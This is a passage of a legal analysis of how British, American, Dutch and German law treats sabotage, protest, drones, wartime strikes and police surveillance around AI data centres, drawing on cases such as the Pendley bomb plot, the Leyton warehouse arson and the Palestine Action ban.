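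American courts are less willing to issue injunctions against people who are not parties to the case. A federal injunction normally covers the parties, their agents and people who act together with them after receiving notice. A data-centre company could get an injunction against a named group that had announced a blockade, but it would usually have to rely on trespass law against an unconnected person who turned up the next day.

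### Drones

Drones can fly over fences, and private owners can do little to stop them. In Britain, the NPSA's *CUAS Making Your Site Ready* (2025) gives counter-drone advice to those protecting national infrastructure, sensitive sites and crowded places. A site operator can watch for drones and report them, but jamming the signal is generally an offence, and shooting a drone down could break the law and endanger people.

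Military sites have stronger rules. Since 19 February 2026, drones have needed an exemption to fly in new restricted areas over certain Ministry of Defence prohibited places, as the CAA's *DRONE ONLY* (2026) explains. The sites include Portsmouth naval base and the ministry's Abbey Wood offices, according to heliguy's *New restrictions stop drones flying close to MoD sites* (2026). In Conventus Law's *Flight restriction zones, protected spaceports and ‘prohibited places’*, Simon Phippard of the law firm Bird & Bird wrote that nobody had produced a definitive list of prohibited places, although an unauthorised flight over one could be an offence at any height. The new restrictions do not identify private buildings that are prohibited places only because of how they are used.

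In the United States, a company that shoots down a drone risks prosecution for destroying an aircraft, and federal law also bans private signal jamming. A 2026 bill from Senator Tom Cotton, the Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense Act, would change this for sites that the Secretary of Homeland Security designates. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *New Republican Legislation Could Be Arming BlackRock-Owned Data Centers* reports that owners could use jammers, nets, directed-energy systems and guns. Representative Matt Van Epps introduced the same text in the House.

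The bill does not name data centres, but Cotton told the news service that AI data centres could qualify if the department, after consulting the Department of Energy, designated them as high-risk. He thought their energy use and their importance to the economy or national security could support this. Designation would give a private company a power to use force, which neither British critical-infrastructure status nor the American sector list does.

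Supporters of the bill point to the size of the investment and the low cost of an attack. Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, spoke in May of one-gigawatt data centres worth $50 billion or more and of terrorists with $3,000 drones. Christabel Randolph of the Center for AI and Digital Policy replied that disabling aircraft is a job for the state, and that the bill would transfer it to companies with commercial interests and little public accountability. Both have a point. A guard who sees a drone carrying explosives cannot wait half an hour for the police, but many drones over data centres will carry only cameras.

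Some of those cameras may record things the owner would prefer to hide. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center used aerial thermal images to argue that Elon Musk's xAI was running far more gas turbines at its Memphis data centre than it had sought permits for. Cotton says owners could act only against a "credible threat" to the facility. Whether a campaigner's drone would be safe depends on how the government defined that phrase and how closely anyone checked an owner's decision after it had brought a drone down.

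## Sabotage of a data centre

Someone who smashes a cooling pump at a data centre commits criminal damage, as they would at any other premises. Sabotage is narrower, covering only deliberate damage or disabling meant to impair a facility. Lawmakers who make it a separate offence usually add a condition about the attacker's aim, the kind of target or who is behind the attack.

In everyday use, sabotage means damaging a site in order to disable it. That includes a campaigner who wrecks a data centre's pump to stop the servers, and a man whom a foreign intelligence service pays to do the same, but not a thief who wrecks the pump for its copper. The law is narrower, since the main American sabotage statute requires an intent to harm national defence and the British one requires a link to a foreign power. Neither would normally cover the campaigner, whom prosecutors would charge with ordinary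 criminal damage.

### Federal law in the United States

The most useful federal statute against a violent attack is the arson law, 18 U.S.C. 844(i), which applies to anyone who maliciously uses fire or an explosive to damage, or try to damage, property that has a role in interstate commerce. A data centre with customers in several states easily meets that test. An unfinished one might not, because the Supreme Court limited the law to property in active commercial use in *Jones v. United States* (2000), a case about a petrol bomb thrown into a family home. A prosecutor could argue that an unfinished data centre still qualifies because construction is itself a business.

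Other federal statutes depend on the method of attack or on a connection with government or energy:

| Statute | What it protects | Main condition | Longest sentence if nobody is hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 844(i) | Property in commercial use | Fire or an explosive | 20 years |
| 18 U.S.C. 1030 | Computers that affect interstate commerce | Intentional damage by code or command | 10 years for a first offence |
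| 18 U.S.C. 1362 | Communications systems | Government control, or a military or civil-defence use | 10 years |
| 18 U.S.C. 1366 | Energy facilities, even unfinished ones | Damage above $100,000, or a significant interruption | 20 years |
| 18 U.S.C. 2155 | National-defence material, premises and utilities | Intent to obstruct national defence | 20 years |

None of these five statutes is specific to data centres, though the energy statute could protect a data centre's private substation. The substation distributes electricity, so a gunman who disabled it might face the same maximum sentence as a bomber. The computer statute would cover a hacker who shut down the chillers from abroad, because its definition of damage includes making a system unavailable, even if the machines are unharmed.

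If someone smashes servers in a commercial data centre with a sledgehammer, using no fire, explosives or code, prosecutors would probably have to rely on state law unless the centre does government or defence work. This gap in federal law is less serious than it may seem, because wrecking even one rack of AI chips is a serious felony in most states.

The last statute in the table, part of the federal sabotage chapter (18 U.S.C. 2151–2156), is hard to use against protesters. In 2012 three peace activists cut through the fences of the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, painted slogans and splashed blood on a building that stored uranium. A jury convicted them of sabotage, but a federal appeals court overturned those convictions in *United States v. Walli* (2015). The government had to prove that they intended to interfere with the country's ability to wage war or defend itself, and general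 statements about the plant's importance did not prove this. Prosecutors would have the same difficulty if they argued only that AI is vital to national security. They would have a stronger case against someone who attacked a data hall because it ran the army's targeting software.

Section 2153 of the same chapter allows up to 30 years in prison for similar acts during a war or a declared national emergency. It too requires an intent to obstruct defence.

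### The plot against an Amazon data centre

Seth Pendley, a 28-year-old Texan, planned to blow up an Amazon data centre in Virginia. He described the idea to a confidential source on the messaging app Signal in January 2021. He sent the source a list of data-centre addresses in February and later a hand-drawn map with routes in and out, according to *Texas Man Pleads Guilty to Plotting to Attack Data Centers* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Texas).

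The source introduced Pendley to an FBI employee posing as an explosives dealer. On 8 April Pendley collected what he thought were bombs, learned how to arm them and loaded them into his car. The devices were inert, and officers arrested him on the spot. Prosecutors charged him with a malicious attempt to destroy a building with an explosive, which carries 5 to 20 years in prison. He pleaded guilty in June and was sentenced to 10 years on 1 October, as the office reported in *Texas Man Sentenced to 10 Years for Plotting to Attack Data Centers*.

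Under the arson law, the prosecutors did not need to prove that the building was critical infrastructure, that the bombs could have worked, or that the FBI and the CIA used the servers, as Pendley believed. He also hoped to "kill off about 70% of the internet", which the loss of one building could not have done. If the charge had depended on the likely disruption, his lawyers could have called experts to argue that Amazon's other sites would have taken over much of the work.

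Louisiana's recent amendments allow prison sentences of up to 20 years for stealing critical infrastructure. Federal law sets the same maximum for bombing a data centre if no one is hurt.

### The British offence and its foreign-power condition

Under the Criminal Damage Act 1971, anyone who intentionally or recklessly damages another person's property without lawful excuse can go to prison for up to ten years. The maximum is life if the attacker uses fire, or intends to endanger someone's life or is reckless about doing so. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers attacks by hackers, and its maximum sentence is also life in the worst cases, such as those that cause serious damage to national security.

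Ministers nevertheless wanted a separate offence. The UK government's factsheet *Sabotage* (2025) explains that Parliament had not written the older laws with state-sponsored attacks in mind, and it mentions data centres among the systems that need protection. The result was section 12 of the *National Security Act 2023*, which carries up to life imprisonment. A prosecutor must prove four things:

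- The person's conduct damaged an asset, which can be property, an electronic system or information anywhere in the world.
- The person intended the damage or was reckless about it.
- The person acted for a purpose that they knew, or ought reasonably to have known, was prejudicial to the safety or interests of the United Kingdom.
- The conduct met the foreign-power condition.

"Damage" under section 12 includes contamination, interference and even a temporary loss of function. If a foreign agent closed a cooling valve at a data centre, the servers might shut themselves down safely and restart an hour later. Under the 1971 Act, courts usually look for some physical change to the property, so the agent could argue that he had damaged nothing, but he would not have that argument under section 12. The factsheet goes further and includes malware that nobody has yet activated and safety work that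 a contractor leaves undone on a foreign power's instructions.

The foreign-power condition excludes most protesters from the offence. A person meets it if they act for or on behalf of a foreign power and know, or reasonably ought to know, that they are doing so. The part of the Act headed *Foreign power condition and foreign power threat activity* (2023) also covers a person who intends to benefit a foreign power, and the prosecutor need not identify which one. Someone who burned AI chips because they wanted China to win the race in AI could therefore meet the condition even if they had never spoken to a Chinese official. A campaigner who wants every country to stop building AI would not meet it, even if a rival government welcomed the fire.

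The Official Secrets Act 1911 required a purpose prejudicial to the state but, unlike section 12, no foreign sponsor. In *Chandler v Director of Public Prosecutions* (1962), the House of Lords upheld the convictions under that Act of anti-nuclear campaigners who had planned to enter an air base in Essex and ground its aircraft. The modern offence of entering a prohibited place for a harmful purpose doesn't require a foreign sponsor either, so a campaigner at a data centre that does military work faces a greater legal risk from that offence than from section 12.

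German law has a broader offence of computer sabotage, in section 303b of the Criminal Code, which a campaigner with no foreign backer could commit. It covers serious interference with data processing that is of substantial importance to someone else, including by physically wrecking the equipment. The maximum sentence is five years in prison where a business or public authority depends on the processing, and ten years in especially serious cases, such as those that harm the supply of vital goods or services.

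### The Leyton warehouse fire

On the night of 20 March 2024, a man poured petrol around warehouses in Leyton, east London, and set them alight while an accomplice filmed him. The businesses inside sent aid and Starlink satellite equipment to Ukraine. Dylan Earl, then 20, had arranged the fire for the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, after making contact through the messaging app Telegram. The sentencing remarks in *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (Central Criminal Court, 2025) put the total damage at about £1.3 million. A lorry driver tried to fight the fire, and flats stood five metres from the warehouse wall.

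Police arrested Earl on 10 April 2024, and prosecutors charged him nine days later. The main charge was aggravated arson under the 1971 Act, which means arson by someone who intends to endanger life or, as here, is reckless about it. Five men went to prison for it:

| Defendant | Part in the fire | Conviction | Custody for the arson | Consecutive terms for other crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dylan Earl | Arranged it for Wagner | Pleaded guilty | 9 years | 6 years for preparing further attacks, 2 for drugs |
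| Jake Reeves | Recruited Mensah | Pleaded guilty | 9 years | 3 years for agreeing to take a foreign intelligence service's money |
| Nii Mensah | Recruited two others and filmed the fire | After trial | 9 years | None |
| Jakeem Rose | Lit the fire | After trial | 8 years | 10 months for carrying a knife |
| Ugnius Asmena | Recruited the driver and waited in the car | After trial | 7 years | None |

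The account of the case published by the CPS, which prosecutes crime in England and Wales, lists no charge of sabotage under section 12. That charge would have been hard to prove against four of the men. The prosecution accepted that they had not known about Wagner when the fire began, so it would have had to prove that they ought to have known. Section 12 fits Earl's conduct much better, but he admitted aggravated arson, which already carried a possible life sentence.

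The foreign link still affected Earl's punishment. The Sentencing Act 2020 requires judges to treat meeting the foreign-power condition as an aggravating factor, and Earl was the only one of the five who met it. The judge also found that the arson had a terrorist connection, which applied to all five. It is hard to say how much time the foreign link added. Earl and Mensah each received nine years in custody for the fire, but Earl's term included a reduction for pleading guilty. Earl will also spend six years on licence afterwards, compared with one for Mensah.

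Prosecutors seem to have made a similar choice in a later case. *Belarusian national security suspect from Rutland in court over alleged arson plot* (Pennink, 2026) reports that police arrested a man on suspicion of section 12 sabotage that February, but that the charge was conspiracy to commit arson against a vehicle. The charge had not been proved at that stage. Two cases are too few to establish a policy, but arson is easier to prove than a foreign sponsor's involvement.

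The same approach would work if someone paid by Russia burned a British data centre, and a case in Lithuania suggests that this is plausible. *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026), by the British charity the Conflict and Environment Observatory (CEOBS), covers an attempted arson at a data centre in Vilnius, reported on 18 October 2026, which the Lithuanian prime minister blamed on Russia. CEOBS thinks the real target was probably Starlink equipment, which was also part of the target at Leyton.

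### Balloons over a fence in Amsterdam

One night in July 2026, activists from the Dutch branch of Extinction Rebellion, a climate protest movement, threw dozens of balloons filled with chemicals and acrylic paint over the fence of a data centre building site in Amsterdam. The data centre was reportedly meant for Microsoft, and protesters occupied the same site that November. 24tv.ua's *Нападение на центр обработки данных Microsoft* reports that the organisers hoped the chemicals would eat into the concrete foundation and corrode the steel inside it.

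The developer, Pure Data Centres, reported no damage to the foundation and no delay. It went to the police and said it would take legal action. The technology site The Register doubted that the method could work, according to CNews' *Стройплощадку дата-центра Microsoft закидали «бомбочками» с кислотой*. The activists promised similar attacks at other sites.

In English law, the activists could be charged even if it is doubtful that they caused any damage. Someone who tries to damage property can be guilty of an attempt even if the method could never have worked, as Pendley was despite his inert bombs. The activists' intent would be easy to prove because they had publicly explained what they were trying to do. The paint might also support a charge of completed criminal damage. In *Hardman v Chief Constable of Avon and Somerset* (1986), peace campaigners had painted human figures on a pavement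 with paint that rain would have washed away. The court still found criminal damage because the council had paid to clean it off.

The Dutch result is less certain. In the Netherlands, damaging someone else's property carries up to two years in prison, and attempting it is also a crime. But Dutch courts have traditionally not punished attempts made with means that could never have worked. The outcome could therefore depend on whether the mixture was merely too weak or could not have harmed a foundation in any quantity.

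It is also debatable whether an unfinished data centre is infrastructure. The site served nobody in July, and a ruined foundation would have delayed the developer and cost it money without interrupting any hospital or bank. The Dutch Criminal Code has a heavier penalty for damaging computer systems, telecommunications and electricity works in public use, but a foundation with no computers on it does not fit that description. However, Pure DC's *Pure Data Centres launches new Amsterdam data centre fully leased* (2025) had announced months earlier that a customer had leased the whole site, so that customer was already relying on its completion.

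The better argument for treating this as sabotage of infrastructure is that, if the chemicals had worked as the activists hoped, the foundation might have weakened slowly and failed after the building was full of servers and staff. That would be much worse than a broken window on a building site. A law could punish anyone who intends to cause damage that will impair the finished facility, without treating all damage to a building site as sabotage of infrastructure.

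The site's own substation was already working in July, according to CNews, so damage there would have affected equipment in use and might have endangered people. Under American law, it would not matter whether the substation was finished, because the federal energy statute expressly covers facilities under construction.

The protesters who occupied the site on 6 November entered openly. NDTV's *Protesters Climb Crane, Set Off Flares At Microsoft Data Centre Site* (2026) reports that a member of the group behind the break-in told a Dutch broadcaster that they wanted to keep construction from moving forward. A person can intend to obstruct construction without intending to damage anything. Africanews' *Netherlands* (2026) describes activists who climbed the fence on ladders and then cut an opening for others. The police suspected everyone they detained of trespass, but only some of damage or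 of taking things from the site, according to Інше ТВ's *У Європі почалися протести проти дата-центрів* (2026). Someone who walked through an opening that another person had cut is a trespasser, but treating them as a saboteur would require further evidence.

### When the attacker is an army

In March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. The Indian newspaper Mint reports that the attacks cut electricity and set off fire-suppression systems, whose water ruined more equipment. Six months later Amazon said it could not restore data held only at two of the sites, although most customers had resumed work elsewhere from backups.

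Ukrainian drones hit three data centres of the Russian technology company Yandex in October, in retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukrainian facilities. The strikes disrupted email, payment and navigation services. The buildings also housed three supercomputers with American AI chips, which Russia cannot easily replace. Ukraine then struck an unfinished data centre belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. CEOBS cites a conservative count of 27 wartime attacks on data centres by 17 October. Russia had already targeted Ukrainian government data centres with some of its first cruise missiles in 2022.

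When a country designates a site as critical infrastructure, the designation binds officials, operators and others who are subject to that country's law. It does not protect the site from an enemy's armed forces. The law of war governs what those forces may attack, and an opposing state generally cannot prosecute soldiers for acts of war that comply with it. A soldier who deliberately attacks a civilian building can be tried for a war crime, whether or not the building was designated.

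The law of armed conflict divides objects into civilian objects, which nobody may attack, and military objectives. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage at the time. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the treaty. Iran is not, but the International Committee of the Red Cross considers the definition binding on every state as customary law.

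A data centre meets the first test for a military objective by its use if it runs the army's targeting software, but not if it stores only hospital records. If one building does both, most lawyers regard the whole building as a military objective, even if the army rents only one rack in a hundred. If the army's servers are in a separate building on the same campus, only that building qualifies.

An attack is also unlawful if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Destroying a large public cloud to disable one rack used by an army would be very hard to justify, particularly if hospitals depended on the cloud. The attacker must also take feasible precautions, such as striking a dedicated power feed instead of the server hall if that would achieve the same result.

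Lost data is hard to fit into this calculation. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, records the majority view of its experts that data is not an "object" in the legal sense. On that view, the permanent loss of a company's records in the Gulf might count for less than the damage to the building that held them. The Red Cross disagrees about essential civilian data.

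Whether the strikes in the Gulf and Russia were lawful depends on what the buildings were used for and what the attackers knew. The disruption to email and payments shows that civilians relied on Yandex's sites, but it doesn't rule out military use. Retaliation alone doesn't justify a strike, because the Protocol forbids reprisals against civilian objects. The unfinished Sberbank building could qualify as a military target only through its purpose, meaning its intended future use, so Ukraine would need good evidence that the Russian military was going to use it. The United States takes a broader view and accepts targets that economically sustain an enemy's war effort, which might include a major bank's computers, but many other governments and lawyers reject that view.

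Under section 2155, a prosecutor must persuade an American court that a data centre is vital to national defence. That argument would also form part of an enemy's case for bombing it. Describing the centre as vital would not settle either case, but the facts behind the description might. Governments can reduce the danger by keeping military computing out of buildings that civilians depend on. The Protocol already requires them to protect civilian objects under their control from the dangers of military operations, as far as is feasible.

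## Terrorism law and the monitoring of opponents

The men who burned the Leyton warehouse went to prison for arson, but the judge also found that the fire had a terrorist connection. Terrorism law can therefore affect a property damage case even if nobody is hurt. In Britain it also lets ministers ban a group, and police can then arrest supporters who have damaged nothing. American officials cannot ban a domestic group this way, but American police intelligence offices have warned that extremists probably want to attack data centres. They have listed ordinary protest among the warning signs.

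### When damage becomes terrorism

Under section 1 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000, damage to property is terrorism if it meets three conditions:

- The damage is serious.
- The person designed the act to influence a government, or to intimidate the public or a section of it.
- The person acted to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause.

An attacker who uses explosives or a firearm needs to meet only the first and third parts of the definition. The UK Supreme Court's *R (Ammori) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026) lists the alternatives to serious damage, including an act designed to seriously disrupt an electronic system. A hacker who shut down a data centre to make ministers halt AI development could therefore meet the definition without causing physical damage.

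The Act does not make terrorism itself an offence, but other powers depend on its definition of terrorism. Police can arrest a suspected terrorist without a warrant and, with a judge's approval, hold them for up to 14 days before charge. A court that finds a terrorist connection must treat it as a reason for a longer sentence.

The American definition of domestic terrorism, in 18 U.S.C. 2331(5), is narrower than the British one. It covers only crimes that are dangerous to human life and appear intended to intimidate or coerce civilians, or to influence government through intimidation, coercion or extreme violence. A campaigner who smashes the servers in an empty hall at night because she wants the government to stop AI development would probably meet the British definition, but not the American one, because she endangered nobody.

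Domestic terrorism is not a federal crime, and section 2331 sets no penalty. The label mainly helps investigators. In a terrorism case, for example, a federal judge can issue search warrants for places outside the judge's district.

A separate definition, "federal crime of terrorism" in 18 U.S.C. 2332b(g)(5), affects sentences. It applies to an offence on a statutory list that is calculated to influence government conduct by intimidation or coercion, or to retaliate for it. There is no general requirement that the offence endanger life. The list includes arson of commercial property, serious computer damage and damage to energy facilities, so it covers most of the federal charges prosecutors could bring over an attack on a data centre. It does not include ordinary state offences such as criminal mischief.

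### Jessica Reznicek's eight years

The case of Jessica Reznicek, an Iowa climate activist, shows how much the federal terrorism label can add to a sentence. She and Ruby Montoya set fire to machinery on the Dakota Access pipeline in November 2016, and in 2017 they burned holes in the pipeline's valves with cutting torches. Nobody was hurt. In July 2017 they stood outside the state utilities regulator's offices and announced what they had done. Reznicek later pleaded guilty to conspiring to damage an energy facility.

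Federal guidelines recommend a range of sentences based on the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's criminal record. The terrorism adjustment raises the seriousness of the offence by at least 12 levels and puts the defendant in the worst category for criminal record, whatever they have done before. It raised Reznicek's recommended range from 37 to 46 months to 210 to 240 months.

Judges do not have to follow the guidelines, and in June 2021 the judge sentenced Reznicek to eight years. Her lawyers argued on appeal that she had targeted a private company, not the government. The appeals court did not decide the point, because the judge had said that she would have imposed eight years even without the adjustment. The adjustment may still have influenced the sentence, since without it the judge would have started from a recommended maximum of 46 months and had to justify more than doubling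 it.

The unanswered question would matter in a case about a private data centre. Someone who burns a server hall solely to bankrupt its owner is not trying to coerce a government. But if an arsonist publishes a letter promising more fires until Congress bans large training runs, prosecutors have the evidence they need of intent to coerce the government.

British judges can also lengthen a sentence for ordinary damage if they find a terrorist connection. In June 2026 a judge sentenced four members of Palestine Action, a British group that opposed arms sales to Israel, for a raid on a factory near Bristol owned by the Israeli arms company Elbit. AEJ UK's *Appeal court rules ban on Palestine Action is lawful* (2026) reports that the raid caused more than £1 million of damage and that the judge gave longer terms because of a terrorist connection. HR NEWS's *Britain's Crackdown on Palestine Solidarity*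 reports that the jury had not considered that connection. The case involved injury as well as damage, because one of the four fractured a police sergeant's spine with a sledgehammer.

### The ban on Palestine Action

Section 3 of the Terrorism Act lets the Home Secretary ban, or "proscribe", an organisation that she believes commits, prepares for, promotes or encourages terrorism. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the ban. Belonging to a banned group or inviting support for it carries up to 14 years in prison (Vilches Arguello, 2026, *UK anti-Israel group Palestine Action wins Supreme Court appeal bid*). Wearing or carrying something that suggests support carries up to six months in prison and a £5,000 fine.

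On 20 June 2025 three Palestine Action activists broke into RAF Brize Norton, an air base in Oxfordshire, and damaged two military planes with spray paint. Yvette Cooper, then Home Secretary, confirmed the ban on Palestine Action the same day, and it took effect on 5 July.

The break-in was not the legal basis for the ban. According to the Court of Appeal's *Press Summary Huda Ammori v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), a group of government experts had unanimously supported a ban in March. The three incidents of serious damage that counted as terrorism were all at arms companies' premises, in Glasgow, Kent and Bristol. Those sites resemble a commercial data centre more closely than an air base does.

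Lawyers for Huda Ammori, the co-founder challenging the ban, said in written arguments that the group had carried out 385 actions over five years. On that count, fewer than 1 per cent met the definition of terrorism. The Act sets no minimum share, and the Home Office argues that serious property damage can be terrorism without violence or intent to endanger life, as The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026) reports.

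Most of the people police have arrested since the ban on Palestine Action did not take part in any raid. Police had arrested roughly 3,000 people for holding signs by the end of July 2026, according to Reuters' *Britain's ban on Palestine Action group to be considered by top court*. By mid-June, prosecutors had charged more than 700 people with the offence that carries up to six months in prison.

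Judges have disagreed about whether this is lawful:

- In February 2026 the High Court ruled against the ban. It held that Cooper had misapplied her own policy on proscription and had interfered disproportionately with freedom of expression and assembly.
- In June the Court of Appeal reversed that decision on both points. It accepted that the ban would have a "chilling effect" on people afraid of seeming to support the group, but gave more weight to the risk of future attacks. It found that the group worked through covert cells, and that no less intrusive measure would have done the same job.
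- The Supreme Court heard Ammori's appeal on 4 and 5 November, only on whether the ban is compatible with the rights to expression and assembly. It reserved judgment. Later that month UA.News' *UN committee warns against misuse of laws amid UK case* reported that the decision was still pending.

If the ban survives, a Home Secretary could use the same power against a group that repeatedly wrecked data centres to change government policy on AI. She would first need to believe that the group was concerned in terrorism, and a court could find the ban disproportionate if the damage was rare or the group worked openly. A residents' association that opposed a planning application would fall far short of the test. But if ministers banned a group of saboteurs, a resident who carried the group's placard at a lawful march could commit an offence, even if she had joined the march only out of concern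 for her water supply.

### The Philadelphia bulletin

No American statute gives officials a comparable power over domestic groups. American opponents of data centres are more likely to encounter a fusion centre, an office where federal, state and local police share intelligence. In December 2025 one such centre, the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center inside the Philadelphia Police Department, sent other agencies a bulletin about threats to AI data centres.

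The Intercept's *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* published the bulletin, which described domestic violent extremists as "likely interested in targeting" AI data centres but acknowledged "a lack of specific information on plans" to do so around Philadelphia. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media* adds that the threat assessment was made with "medium confidence" and relied on news articles, a journal article and open-source reports from the Department of Homeland Security. The Inquirer could not independently verify the document, and a police spokesman declined to discuss it.

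The analysts had found some alarming material. Purportedly local internet users had written about burning data centres down or visiting them with explosives. Commenters on a Facebook post had discussed a proposed Amazon site near Berwick, Pennsylvania, as a possible target. Other material was much weaker evidence of a threat, including a widely shared meme about feeling morally obliged to sabotage data centres and a blog post calling for a "Butlerian Jihad", a war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels.

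The most contentious passage lists signs that the threat is growing in the short term. These include small acts of vandalism, but also "more disruptive First Amendment activity", online calls for boycotts or protests, and extensive criticism of higher electricity bills, which would include a customer complaining about her bill at a public meeting.

The police spokesman, Sergeant Gripp, said that such assessments provide "situational awareness" and do not treat lawful speech as criminal. His statement describes their legal effect fairly but does not explain how complaints about bills help the police predict an attack.

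### What Wired found

The Philadelphia bulletin was one of many. In May 2026 *Wired* reported on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished documents from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centres. *Anti-Tech Extremism Worries the Same Federal Government That's Been Fueling Anti-Tech Extremism* (Brown, 2026) describes a warning from New York's intelligence and counterterrorism bureau that upheaval from AI over the next five years could fuel large protests, which could turn into unrest and "anti-tech violent extremist activity". Android Authority reports that the term seems to be new and that *Wired* had not found it in any public FBI or Homeland Security document.

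Some of the documents separate violence from dissent better than others. SOFX's *FBI, DHS Track ‘Anti-Tech Extremism’ as AI Backlash Grows* (2026) reports that analysts at the Northern Virginia Regional Intelligence Center wrote that anti-government extremists had carried out "pre-operational planning" against data centres. If true, that is a proper matter for the police. According to Brown, however, a March report from the same centre also covered constitutionally protected events, including several "Tesla Takedown" protests against Elon Musk's car company.

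At least one regional centre listed photographing a data centre as suspicious activity. An attacker might well photograph a site before cutting its fence, but a journalist, a surveyor or a neighbour documenting generator noise might also take photographs. In Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’*, Spencer Reynolds, a lawyer at the civil-rights organisation NAACP Legal Defense Fund, calls suspicious-activity reports "incredibly unreliable". He argues that permissive standards let officers see what they expect to see.

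### Memorandum 7

President Trump set the federal government's priorities on 25 September 2025, when he signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7, *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (White House, 2025). The memorandum directs the FBI's Joint Terrorism Task Forces, in which federal agents work with local police, to coordinate a strategy against political violence. Its target, as quoted in the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Presidential Memorandum Signals Expanded Use of Counterterrorism Tools* (2025), is violence and intimidation meant to suppress "lawful political activity" or obstruct the rule of law.

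The White House's official summary, *President Donald J. Trump Develops New Strategy to Counter Domestic Terrorism* (2025), omits the memorandum's word "political". This could matter at a construction site. Building a data centre is lawful but not usually political, so an intimidating blockade fits the summary's wording better than the memorandum's.

Trump also listed trespass and destruction of property among the politically motivated acts he wanted the Attorney General to prioritise. He cannot change the statutory definition of domestic terrorism by memorandum, so someone who climbs a fence with a banner still falls outside it unless the act is dangerous to human life. But federal agents might take more interest in such a protester than before.

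Memorandum 7 does not mention AI or data centres. Attack of the Fanboy's *US law enforcement has one domestic target in sight* connects the memorandum to the fusion-centre reports, partly because Trump associated political violence with anti-capitalist beliefs, which some opponents of AI companies hold. The connection is plausible but unproven. State and local governments run the fusion centres, and analysts at several of them could have noticed the backlash against AI without the White House prompting them.

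More direct evidence of federal interest in opponents of AI dates from September 2026. *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”* (Klippenstein, 2026) reports that Trump blamed opposition to AI on China in the same week that the Justice Department warned people about acting for foreign powers, including at demonstrations. The department did not identify any particular protests. The foreign-agent laws generally require some form of direction, control or agreement to act for a foreign principal, so an American who opposes a data centre for her own reasons does not become a foreign agent just because the Chinese government would also like it to fail.

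### Whether angry speech predicts an attack

The police have good reason to read public threats. SOFX reports that the man accused of the petrol-bomb attack on the home of OpenAI's Sam Altman in April 2026 is charged with attempted murder. It also reports, citing the Justice Department, that investigators found a document titled "Your Last Warning", which set out his opposition to AI and listed executives he allegedly meant to target. The Indianapolis councillor whose home someone shot at that month had supported a data centre. The Philadelphia analysts had been right to expect that hostility to AI might lead to violence, although both attacks were on homes rather than data centres.

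Online posts can also expose a real plot. The FBI began investigating Seth Pendley, who tried to bomb an Amazon data centre in 2021, after a member of the public reported his posts on a militia forum. The posts hinted at a plan to do something dangerous, which made them far more useful to investigators than a general dislike of Amazon would have been.

Opposition to data centres is a poor predictor of violence because so many people share it. Suppose a region has a million opponents, ten of whom would ever attack a site. An indicator that correctly flagged nine of the ten and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the other opponents would flag about 10,000 harmless people. Fewer than one in a thousand of those flagged would be dangerous. Criticism of electricity bills would be a much less accurate indicator, because it would flag far more than 1 per cent of harmless opponents and might miss all the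 attackers.

Indicators are less intrusive when analysts use them to judge the general level of risk rather than to pick out individuals, but they are no more accurate. Protests can grow because a council is about to vote, even when the number of people willing to start a fire hasn't changed. Posts that name a site, a method or a date are much better evidence, and the police can look for those without recording every boycott.

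Civil-liberties lawyers also worry that people will stop speaking if they think the police are watching. Paul Hetznecker, a civil-rights lawyer in Philadelphia, told The Intercept that he hoped closer scrutiny would not chill discussion of how data centres affect their neighbours. Monitoring has not stopped the movement, as opponents held protests in 42 states on one day in July, weeks after the documents became public. But it is difficult to measure how many people it has deterred from speaking or protesting.

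### What a bulletin can lead to

A bulletin does not create an offence or prove anything in court. To charge someone over a post about burning data centres, prosecutors must show that it was a genuine threat, an incitement to imminent crime or part of a real plot. Much angry talk online is none of these, so the First Amendment protects it.

A bulletin can still influence where officers go and whom they question. Suppose a woman photographs a data centre's gas turbines from a public road. A guard who has seen photography described as suspicious reports her, and the report reaches a fusion centre. An officer may then approach her and ask what she is doing. Photographing a visible building would not normally give the officer the reasonable suspicion of a crime needed to detain her, but her name may stay in a police database.

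Under 28 CFR Part 23, criminal-intelligence systems that receive certain federal grants may not store information about a person's political views unless it relates directly to criminal conduct and there is reasonable suspicion that the person is involved. A bulletin that describes a movement without naming anyone may avoid this restriction. Such a bulletin is also hard to challenge in court. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court held that people could not sue over the army's surveillance of civilian political activity merely because its existence discouraged them from speaking. They had to show a specific present harm or the threat of a specific future one.

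Designating AI as critical infrastructure could bring companies further into this exchange of information. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called in August 2026 for the government to make AI a separate critical-infrastructure category. Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, reports that such a designation would let AI companies and federal agencies exchange more information about US citizens, and that his unnamed sources expect it to be used mainly for surveillance of critics. Most data centres already belong to a sector that shares threat information with the government, so the effect of a new category would depend on what companies could pass on. A report of a cut fence would help the police protect the site, whereas a list of people who spoke against the data centre at a council meeting would mostly identify its critics.

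## Whether the definitions are too vague

A resident who photographs a data centre or marches to its gate can be sure of staying within the law only if she knows which places it protects and which acts it forbids there. Critics of infrastructure offences think she often cannot know. Their argument has four steps:

- A criminal law must give people fair notice of what it forbids.
- Words such as "critical", "vital" and "interfere" do not give that notice.
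- Police, prosecutors and judges therefore decide after the event who is guilty.
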